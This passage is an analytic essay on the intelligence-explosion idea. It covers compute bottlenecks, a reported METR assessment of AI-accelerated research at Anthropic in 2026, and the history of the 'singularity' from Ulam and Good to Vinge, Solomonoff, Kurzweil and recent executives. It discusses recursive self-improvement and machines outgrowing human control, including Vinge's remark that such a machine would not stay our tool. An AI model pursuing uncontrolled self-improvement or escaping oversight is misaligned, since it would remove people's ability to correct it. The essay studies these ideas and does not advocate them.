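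MacAskill and Moorhouse make another argument that depends less on the exact ratio. They estimate that global human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast, so once it rivals the human total, research effort will increase enormously. They think this could bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade, with the largest gains in fields such as mathematics, where researchers don't have to wait for slow or expensive experiments. Like Good's 1962 argument, theirs requires many capable machines but no chain of ever faster redesigns. It therefore can't establish a singularity, since part of the growth comes from people building more computers.

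### Waiting for computers

Slow experiments could set a minimum length for every redesign. Suppose that in the first row of the table, three months of each redesign go to a training run that nobody can shorten, and only the other nine months speed up as before. Ten redesigns then take 5.3 years instead of 3.8. More importantly, no redesign ever takes less than three months, so there is no blow-up. Growth is still very fast, since a machine that doubles its speed every three months becomes 16 times as fast each year. Thorstad's point about the slowest part therefore rules out a singularity in the mathematical sense, but it may do little to prevent an upheaval.

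A shortage of computing power for experiments could do more damage. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

Labour here includes the work of both people and AI. If it doubles while computing power stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46, instead of 2. When *d* is 1.5, this raises the ratio of step times from 0.75 to 1.5/1.46, which is slightly above 1. Each redesign then takes a little longer than the last, so there is no explosion, and ten redesigns take about 11 years.

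Defenders of an intelligence explosion can reply that better software also reduces the computing each experiment needs. If a new algorithm halves the computing needed for training, the same computers can run twice as many experiments, and the second term of the equation grows without new hardware. But if researchers can test an idea only by training a model as large as the best existing ones, larger tests may use up the computing saved.

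The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to answer this question in 2025 with data on four leading AI developers from 2014 to 2024. They fitted two models of how developers combine labour and computing power. In the first, the two were good substitutes, so abundant AI labour could make up for scarce computing power. In the second, which accounted for the growing size of the largest experiments, they were complements, so a shortage of one would hold back the other. The two models thus led to opposite conclusions from the same data about whether computing power is a bottleneck.

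In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) assume that computing power matters a good deal. They propose that companies shift it from capabilities research to uses such as serving customers, and roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. On this estimate, limiting computing power for research would slow the explosion but not prevent it.

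### Physical limits

Several physical limits prevent any machine from becoming infinitely fast, including Bremermann's limit on how much information a gram of matter can process. Walsh adds that a complex phenomenon like intelligence may have limits that we can discover only by observation, like the apparent limit on how many stable relationships a person can maintain. He concedes that human intelligence need not be near any such limit, but sees no reason why the limit should be far above it either.

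If the ceiling is far above us, it hardly affects the argument. In the first row of the table, 20 redesigns take 3.99 years and make the machine about a million times as fast. If the laws of physics stopped the process there, it would make little difference to the people living through it. A ceiling only a few times above the best human researchers would matter much more, and Walsh argues that nobody has ruled one out.

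Walsh also notes that some problems grow harder so quickly that even exponential progress barely affects them. If the work needed to solve a puzzle doubles with each additional piece, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more pieces. He admits that much of AI involves finding shortcuts that avoid the worst cases. Such problems would limit what an intelligent machine could do after an explosion, but they would affect the explosion itself only if designing better machines is one of them.

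### AI research at Anthropic in 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence so far on whether AI is speeding up its own development. METR is a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

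METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The main measurement was the AECI, which had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

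The estimate depends on how one analyses the data. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure was lower either because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress or because Anthropic's models were less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The evidence that progress sped up is fairly good, but the factor of two is much less certain.

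METR was confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the speed-up, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. According to extracts from the assessment quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, AI was mainly assisting human researchers and could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own.

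Tadepalli disputes the 80 per cent figure. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so a company has good reason to buy more computing power for research. He calculates that allowing for this brings AI's share below half. This is plausible, because in Greenblatt's equation labour accounts for only 55 per cent of the effect when both inputs grow at the same rate, and 55 per cent of 80 per cent is 44 per cent. The rest would come from computers that people had bought.

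Reports from staff suggest much larger effects, but they are hard to interpret. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, which METR considered very weak evidence. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were merging 8 times as much code per day as in earlier years, but added that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. From this figure, METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) estimated a gain for research as a whole of more than 2 times per researcher, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. He noted that some of his colleagues disagreed.

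A large speedup in coding could produce a smaller speedup in research. If coding takes up half of a researcher's time and becomes 8 times as fast, the whole job becomes only 1.8 times as fast, because the other half takes as long as before.

### Evidence the public cannot see

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR found no bottleneck likely to prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident of this and had changed its mind several times as it received more information.

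Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that a full account of what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and might give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. If that is a good reason for secrecy, it will become a better one as progress speeds up, and outsiders will have less information about an explosion just as they need it more.

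Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the cause is plausibly AI automating the research. Early in November, Anthropic wrote in a document for its stock-market flotation that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought Anthropic had already met it.

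On 10 November 2026, in an amended version of the document, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current models. Acting on expectations makes sense as a safety measure, because a warning that comes after the event is of little use, but a company's forecast of its own progress is weaker evidence about self-improvement than a measurement.

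METR was more critical of the risk report that Anthropic published in August. It found, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, that the public version understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

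### Algorithms and computing power

A month later, Kaplan published more of the company's data and wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in what models can do. Most Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, fewer than outsiders had usually assumed. In IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, McCandlish concludes that progress may speed up even if training runs don't get much larger, as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms.

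This removes one common argument against an explosion, that every better model needs a much bigger training run and so has to wait for new data centres. The argument that experiments need computing power still applies. A company can train its final model with little computing power after using a great deal to find out how, and Kaplan still called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

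### A sceptical case from 2025

In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (30 November 2025), El Louadi argued that in 60 years nobody had observed anything like the process Good described. He held that experiments in self-improvement gave modest gains for one or two cycles and then levelled off, that people had come up with every important new design, and that performance had followed smooth curves with no sign of acceleration.

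The first claim was doubtful when he made it, because the Darwin Gödel Machine had already improved across 80 rounds. The third claim is now out of date, at least for Anthropic, because even the lowest estimate in METR's assessment is an acceleration.

His evidence for the smooth curve was also weak from the start. He drew the chart's line for observed progress by converting the growth of training compute into expected performance, not by plotting test results. The formula he used, known as a scaling law, is smooth by construction. A sudden improvement in algorithms, however large, could not have appeared on the line.

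El Louadi's better argument was that progress was becoming more expensive. Annual spending on research and development had grown from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a well-known test, had fallen from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. He argued that if AI were making its own improvement easier, each step should cost less.

But MMLU scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, so the gains had to shrink. Going from 44 to 60.1 per cent removes 29 per cent of a model's errors, while going from 89 to 92.6 per cent removes 33 per cent, so the smaller gain in points may be the greater achievement. Rising costs are also compatible with an explosion as long as research ability rises faster, as in the first row of the table.

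What remains of his case is that people still control the process, with AI as a very productive assistant.

### Timing the doublings

METR found a single change of pace, which is consistent with two very different futures. An amount of progress that used to take two years recently took one. If the next equal amount takes six months, the one after that three, and so on, all the remaining steps fit into one more year. Cotra likewise describes superintelligence within a year as the naive extrapolation if the acceleration compounds. If the next amount instead takes another year, and so does the one after it, AI has given research a large one-time boost and growth is steady again at a higher rate.

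Telling these cases apart requires timing several successive doublings of something with natural units, such as training efficiency at a fixed scale, and knowing how much computing power and human labour went into each doubling.

| Successive doublings | Research computers and staff | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| get shorter | stay about the same | the feedback is strong enough for an explosion |
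| get shorter | grow | the added resources may be the cause |
| take equally long | stay about the same | steady exponential growth |
| take equally long | grow | progress would slow if the resources stopped growing |
| get longer | stay about the same | difficulty is growing faster than ability |

The second row describes Anthropic in 2026 if Tadepalli is right about its computing power. The direct test would be to cut off the outside supply, as with a reactor, but no AI company is likely to stop buying computers for an experiment. Researchers therefore have to estimate statistically how much of the speed-up is due to the new computers.

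Several doublings may not be enough to tell whether a process close to the threshold will blow up. If each doubling takes 95 per cent as long as the last, starting from one year, five doublings take 4.5 years and the process blows up after 20 years. If each takes 105 per cent as long, five take 5.5 years and the process never blows up. Ordinary measurement errors could hide a difference of that size. The cases in the first table are much easier to tell apart, because three doublings take 2.3 years in the first row, 3 in the second and 4.75 in the third.

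The release dates of new models introduce a further error, because companies that release models more often can seem to be making faster progress when they are only reporting it in smaller pieces. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, fits eight growth curves to capability scores, ranging from a constant rate of progress to faster forms of growth. It repeats this for four ways of selecting the data, one of which addresses the error by filling in the days between record-setting models with a sloping line.

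Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities that matter most for AI research are becoming harder to measure in public models. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that its best models already get nearly everything right. A saturated test makes progress look slower than it is, so scores could level off even during an intelligence explosion.

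Davidson has asked AI companies to publish how well new algorithms perform with the previous year's computing power, which would remove the effect of scale from the efficiency figures. Data on how companies use their computing power are just as important. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but the company dropped the check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion.

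## How the 1950s ideas became "the singularity"

For a generation after 1958, Ulam's sentence about accelerating technology and Good's argument about machines that design machines had no shared name. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave them one in two stages, ten years apart.

### Vinge's first use of the word

At a 1982 panel at an artificial intelligence conference at Carnegie Mellon University, Vinge used "singularity" for what would happen once technology produced minds better than ours. In a 2008 interview printed in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), Vinge recalled that the roboticist Hans Moravec agreed with everything except the word. Moravec intended to "ride that curve" and thought the transition would look smooth to anyone who took part in it.

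This is a good objection, because it makes the singularity depend on the observer. A change that baffles people who stay as they are may make sense to people or machines whose abilities grow along with it. Vinge accepted in 2008 that his claim might be "a moot point" for this reason.

Vernor Vinge first published his idea of the singularity in January 1983, in a 900-word piece for the magazine *Omni*, which SF Dictionary gives as its earliest example of the term. He wrote that once we created intelligences greater than our own, history would reach a kind of singularity, "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He thought this already affected science fiction writers, who needed a nuclear war to hold back progress if they wanted to set a story more than a century ahead in a world readers could understand.

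Vinge probably did not get the word from Ulam. Vinge's 1983 image came from the physics of black holes, while Ulam's came from complex analysis. In a 2001 interview, Vinge described the panel and the *Omni* piece first, and mentioned Ulam's tribute only when he came to an essay he had written for NASA a decade later, for which he "tried to look at precursors". This suggests that he came across the sentence then. He also told Strange Horizons that people who think about technical progress mostly run into the idea independently. But Vinge was a mathematician and Ulam's tribute appeared in a journal for mathematicians, so he could have seen the phrase years earlier and forgotten it, and none of his statements rules this out.

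### Two claims in one essay

Vinge certainly knew the sentence from Ulam's tribute by the time of his NASA essay. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes both the tribute and Good's 1965 paper, and presents Good's self-improving machines as the cause of the accelerating progress Ulam described. Vinge argued that when intelligence greater than ours drives progress, progress will be much faster and will include the creation of still more intelligent beings in still shorter times. The steady improvement of hardware before then matters mainly because it makes the first of these beings possible.

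Vinge described the singularity as a failure of prediction, a point "where our models must be discarded", and considered superhuman intelligence its essence. He noted that von Neumann seemed to have been thinking of "normal progress", so the 1950s sentence containing the word "singularity" is not about the Singularity as Vinge defined it. In slides for a talk, Vinge (2005) added that a mathematical singularity is a place where some regularity is lost, and that nothing there has to become infinite.

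Vinge also widened Good's argument, which relied on a machine, by adding three other routes to superhuman intelligence: large computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He rejected Good's hope that the machine would be a docile adviser, arguing that it would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits.

Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He also said that if it was not going to happen, hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the ever more complex work of designing it. Hardware did not stop improving then, and about four years remain until 2030.

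### Solomonoff's infinity point

Between Vinge's two pieces, Ray Solomonoff expressed a similar idea in equations, without using the word "singularity". *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) refers to only one event of the 1950s, the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which he had attended. It does not cite Ulam, von Neumann or Good.

He supposed that someone had built machines with human ability in computer science, and enough of them to match all the human computer scientists. Let *c* be the size of the whole community, people and machines together, and let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. If *R* is the rate of spending on new machines, then

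d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*

The first equation means that the community grows as fast as money can buy machines. The second means that computing gets cheaper at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff set *A* at 0.173, so that a community of the original size would halve the price every four years, as he thought people were doing in 1985. Together the equations give

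d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*

Once *c* is large, the *c*² term dominates and growth is hyperbolic, so the community becomes infinite at a definite date for any positive *R*. If *R* is 1, so that a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the human community, the date is about four and a half years away. If *R* is 0.1, it is 11 years away.

Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines would have cost $100 billion then, but after 40 years of falling prices they would cost $100 million. Spending $10 million a year from 2025 would make *R* equal to 0.1 and put what he called the "infinity point" in about 2036. He did not believe in the infinity, since in science an infinity usually means that the equations no longer hold. But he thought a hundredfold increase very likely, which would be as if everything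 from relativity and the aeroplane to the laser and the computer had arrived in a single year.

His own equations make that figure less certain than he implied. With *R* at 0.1, the community takes more than five years to double. It has grown tenfold when about 14 months remain, and a hundredfold only when six weeks remain. He had most reason to distrust that last part of the curve. The second equation also assumes that doubling the number of researchers makes prices fall twice as fast, which did not happen with chips.

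In his paper, Solomonoff treated self-improvement as a milestone on the way to human-level machines. He reported that two well-known programs had failed at it: Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver could not improve its own methods, and Douglas Lenat's Eurisko could not find good rules of thumb for itself. But his equations do not depend on self-improvement. His artificial scientists speed up research because they are numerous and cheap, as in Good's 1962 version of the argument, not because each designs a cleverer one.

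In *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability* (2026), his widow, Grace Solomonoff, calls the infinity point an early version of the Singularity. This description is fair, and in one respect the infinity point fits the name better than later versions do, because his formula has a mathematical singularity.

### Kurzweil's smooth curve

The inventor Ray Kurzweil did more than anyone to popularise the word, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The book quotes Ulam's sentence, Good's 1965 paragraph and Vinge's 1993 essay, but omits important parts of the first two. Kurzweil replaced Ulam's phrase about "changes in the mode of human life" with an ellipsis, which leaves only technology. He ended the passage from Good just before the condition that the machine be docile.

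In a review titled *The Singularity Is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, Williams quotes Kurzweil's definition of the singularity as a future period when technology changes so fast and so deeply that it transforms human life irreversibly. This is claim (a), and Kurzweil's contribution was a large collection of growth curves to support it. In his account, machines that improve their own design are one of the ways the trend continues.

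Kurzweil said that nothing becomes infinite. He held that the rate of innovation doubles every decade, and that the power of information technology grows even faster, at a percentage rate that is itself rising. If the rate of innovation doubled steadily every decade, the 21st century would contain about 15,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000 (Kurzweil estimated around 20,000). Both figures depend on measuring progress in years, which nobody knows how to do.

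He also wrote that the trend was reaching the "knee of the curve", where exponential growth becomes noticeable. But an exponential curve has no knee, and where it seems to bend depends on the scale of the graph. If a quantity doubles every year, it seems to take off at about year 15 on a graph covering 20 years, but seems flat until about year 35 on a graph covering 40.

The same difficulty affects his date of 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the calculation. The calculation starts from a forecast that $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ computations per second in the early 2030s, and combines hardware trends with a guess about how much machine computation it would take to disrupt society. The curve itself does not change course in 2045. The date is much less firm than the trend behind it, because a different guess would change the year.

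### Yudkowsky's three schools

By 2007 the word "singularity" covered so many ideas that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had worked on the risks of advanced AI since 2000, complained of "Singularity paste". Yudkowsky (2007) divided the discussion into three schools, each with a moderate core claim and a stronger one. The last column of the table matches the schools with the texts of the 1950s. Yudkowsky did not make this comparison, although he named Good as an advocate of the third school.

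| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Nearest text of the 1950s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | technological change feeds on itself and speeds up | it follows smooth curves, so one can date future inventions fairly precisely | Ulam's sentence, read as a claim about speed |
| Event Horizon | minds smarter than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction | nobody can predict anything about that future | Ulam's sentence, read as a failure of prediction |
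| Intelligence Explosion | smarter minds can create still smarter minds | the process runs away, like a nuclear chain reaction, and soon reaches superintelligence | Good's lecture of 1958 |

Yudkowsky wrote in this essay that the core claims support one another and that only the strong claims tend to conflict. Someone who extends today's computing trends to 2099, for example, assumes that smarter machines will neither change the pace nor make the future unpredictable. People often cite the essay for the broader claim that the three meanings are incompatible, which Yudkowsky did not make.

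The second strong claim is the weakest of the three. Yudkowsky illustrated it with chess, saying that to know where the computer Deep Blue would move, you would have to play at its level. But a beginner who cannot guess any of its moves can still predict that it will win. Similarly, if we knew what a more intelligent machine was trying to do, we could predict something about the result, even if not the method.

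Yudkowsky also wrote that Vinge had coined the word. Vinge did coin "technological singularity" as a name for the arrival of superhuman minds, but Ulam had applied "singularity" to the course of history 25 years before him.

### Misquotations and wrong dates

Von Neumann died on 8 February 1957, and the *Bulletin* received Ulam's tribute, *John von Neumann 1903–1957* (1958), exactly a year later. Yet *Forbes* printed the famous sentence as von Neumann's own and dated it 1958, as Smith pointed out in *One-a-Day Comments on AI Quotes in Forbes*. The version Smith copied also drops Ulam's opening, "One conversation centered on", and changes "gives" to "give", which turns part of a reported conversation into a complete statement by one person. Computerwoche's *QuickStudy* wrongly dates the conversation itself to 1958.

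Vinge is partly to blame for the misattribution. In 1993 he wrote correctly that Ulam had "paraphrased" von Neumann, but a few lines later he said that von Neumann used the term, and he repeated that claim in the reading list for his 2005 talk. In 2014 Wikipedia's article *Technological singularity* credited von Neumann with coining the term and attributed Ulam's words to him, dating them to the mid-1950s.

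Singularity Weblog's *John von Neumann and the Original Vision of the Technological Singularity* goes further and credits von Neumann with a "working definition" in which progress becomes incomprehensible beyond a certain moment. Ulam's tribute contains no such definition. The definition does resemble one of Vinge's slides from 2005, which cites Ulam for the notion that progress may become "incomprehensibly complex and rapid". People may have started attributing Vinge's summary to von Neumann as they copied it.

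The errors matter because they give a loosely worded recollection the authority of a famous mathematician. Other errors do less harm. Orban's interview dates the idea to the 1940s, and History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"* dates the *Omni* piece to 1993, the year of the NASA essay.

Turing's remark that machines would outstrip "our feeble powers" comes from his talk of about 1951, though some online histories place it in his 1950 paper. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) distinguish the two in a list of earlier discussions. The distinction matters because Turing argued in 1950 that machines could think, but didn't forecast that they would take control until the later talk.

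Good presented his argument in a lecture in December 1958, only seven months after the issue of the *Bulletin* that contained Ulam's tribute to von Neumann. The argument is usually dated to 1965, and Vinge assigned it to the 1960s but von Neumann's to the 1950s.

### Condorcet, Butler and Campbell

Both claims have precursors. The political scientist Mahendra Prasad has argued in *AI Magazine* that the Marquis de Condorcet was the first to propose an intelligence explosion and to model one mathematically. In his *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind*, published in 1795 after his death, Condorcet argued that science improves teaching and that better teaching in turn advances science. He also asked whether endless improvement, for example in the length of human life, would approach a ceiling or pass every limit, and admitted that he did not know.

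The feedback is real and the distinction is careful, but the idea belongs to claim (a) because the improvement passes through schools and people, and no machine designs another. Condorcet also expected the future to continue the progress he had traced through history, without a break. "Intelligence explosion" is a misleading name for this, at least in Good's sense.

Samuel Butler came closer to the idea of self-improving machines. In "Darwin among the Machines", a letter to a New Zealand newspaper in June 1863, he wrote that "we are ourselves creating our own successors" and that people would in time become the inferior race. He was struck by how much faster machines had developed than animals and plants, and he noted that machines already helped to make other machines. In his account, though, people improve the machines, and the change happens over ages. Butler predicted a consequence of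 claim (b), that machines would overtake us, but not the process that is supposed to cause it.

John W. Campbell described that process in fiction. In "The Last Evolution" (1932), aliens attack the earth, humanity dies out, and its machines and their successors inherit the solar system. "The Machine" (1935) is closer to Good's idea. The people of a distant planet build several thinking machines and assign one to make a better machine. It advances slowly at first, but "as it improved itself, it advanced more and more rapidly".

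This is claim (b) in full, more than 20 years before Good's lecture, and it includes the premise Good left unstated, that each improvement makes the next one easier. Campbell's reasons, that the machines could think without a pause and never forgot anything they wanted to remember, resemble those Turing gave in 1951. Good deserves credit for the argument, though not for the idea, because Campbell was writing a story and could simply decree that the improvement speeds up. Good was arguing about machines that he expected engineers to build, and he offered a price and a date.

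### A secular prophecy?

The best-known sociological criticism is that the singularity works as a religious prophecy in technical language. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, developed the comparison in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He found that the popular books of Moravec and Kurzweil share the main elements of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing: dissatisfaction with the present world, the approach of a perfect one, and new bodies for those who will live in it.

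The later texts contain much that fits his argument. Vinge's 1993 essay discusses immortality and a universe "filled with benevolent gods", and in his 2005 slides he jokingly calls the Singularity the "apocalyptic endpoint of radical optimism". Kurzweil expected intelligence to spread until it filled the universe. The texts of the 1950s fit the argument much less well. Ulam made no promises, and Good considered both utopia and extermination possible.

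Yudkowsky called the "geek religion" reading a dreaded fourth meaning of "singularity", because people who adopt it have usually missed all three arguments. The general reply is that an idea's appeal does not determine whether it is true. Fear of nuclear war also resembled a prophecy of the last days, even though the bombs were real. The doomsday equation resembled one too, but it failed because birth rates fell.

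The comparison is still useful as a warning. If people have reasons to want a belief to be true, the number of believers is poor evidence for it, and a forecaster who keeps moving the predicted date should lose credibility.

Smith, who corrected the *Forbes* quotation, calls superintelligence a "rationalist myth". He argues that people think with their whole bodies, and that any small error in simulating so complex a system makes the simulation diverge from the original. This is a reasonable objection to the hope of copying a particular person into a computer. It is a weak objection to Good's argument, because a machine that designs better machines does not have to be a copy of anybody.

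### The declarations of 2025 and 2026

Until recently, everyone in this history placed the singularity in the future. Sam Altman of OpenAI began to make the timing less clear in January 2025, when he posted "near the singularity; unclear which side." Ulam had described a point beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue, so people could hardly be unsure whether they had passed it.

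That June, Altman wrote in "The Gentle Singularity" that we were past the "event horizon" and that the takeoff had started. The phrase "event horizon" suggests Vinge's idea that prediction fails beyond the singularity, but Altman went on to forecast what AI would do in 2026 and 2027, which nobody could do past Vinge's horizon. The essay also has an element of claim (b), since Altman described using AI tools to build better AI as a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", though he accepted that this was not the same as a system rewriting its own code unaided.

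In July 2026 he said that we were now in the singularity, but described it as part of "one crazy exponential" with no single decisive tipping point. He was describing accelerating change without the break that Ulam's word referred to. His view is closest to Kurzweil's, although Kurzweil still dates the singularity to 2045. It also fits what Vinge in 2005 called a soft takeoff, a transition that lasts for years and whose beginning and end people may dispute. Vinge contrasted this with a hard takeoff, which might take less than 100 hours.

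Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, agreed that month that the singularity had arrived. His statement alone fits either claim. In August Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, said the world had entered the singularity on 1 January 2026. Such an exact date fits a sudden break, but Altman had just denied there was one.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that the singularity had begun in 2026. If he meant that AI had started to speed up its own development, he was describing the first stage of Good's process, and METR's assessment of Anthropic provides some evidence for that claim.

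Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said more cautiously on a Stanford podcast that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity". Like Ulam and Good, he placed the event itself in the future. "Foothills" suggests a slope that gets steeper, which is claim (a), but not a cause for the steepening.

Most of these speakers lead companies that sell AI and benefit when investors and customers think a historic change is under way, so their statements are weak evidence that one is. They are better evidence of how much the meaning of "singularity" has changed. In 1958 it meant a point past which ordinary human affairs could not continue. In 2026 executives used it for a year in which those affairs, including their own companies' sales and share offerings, were continuing.
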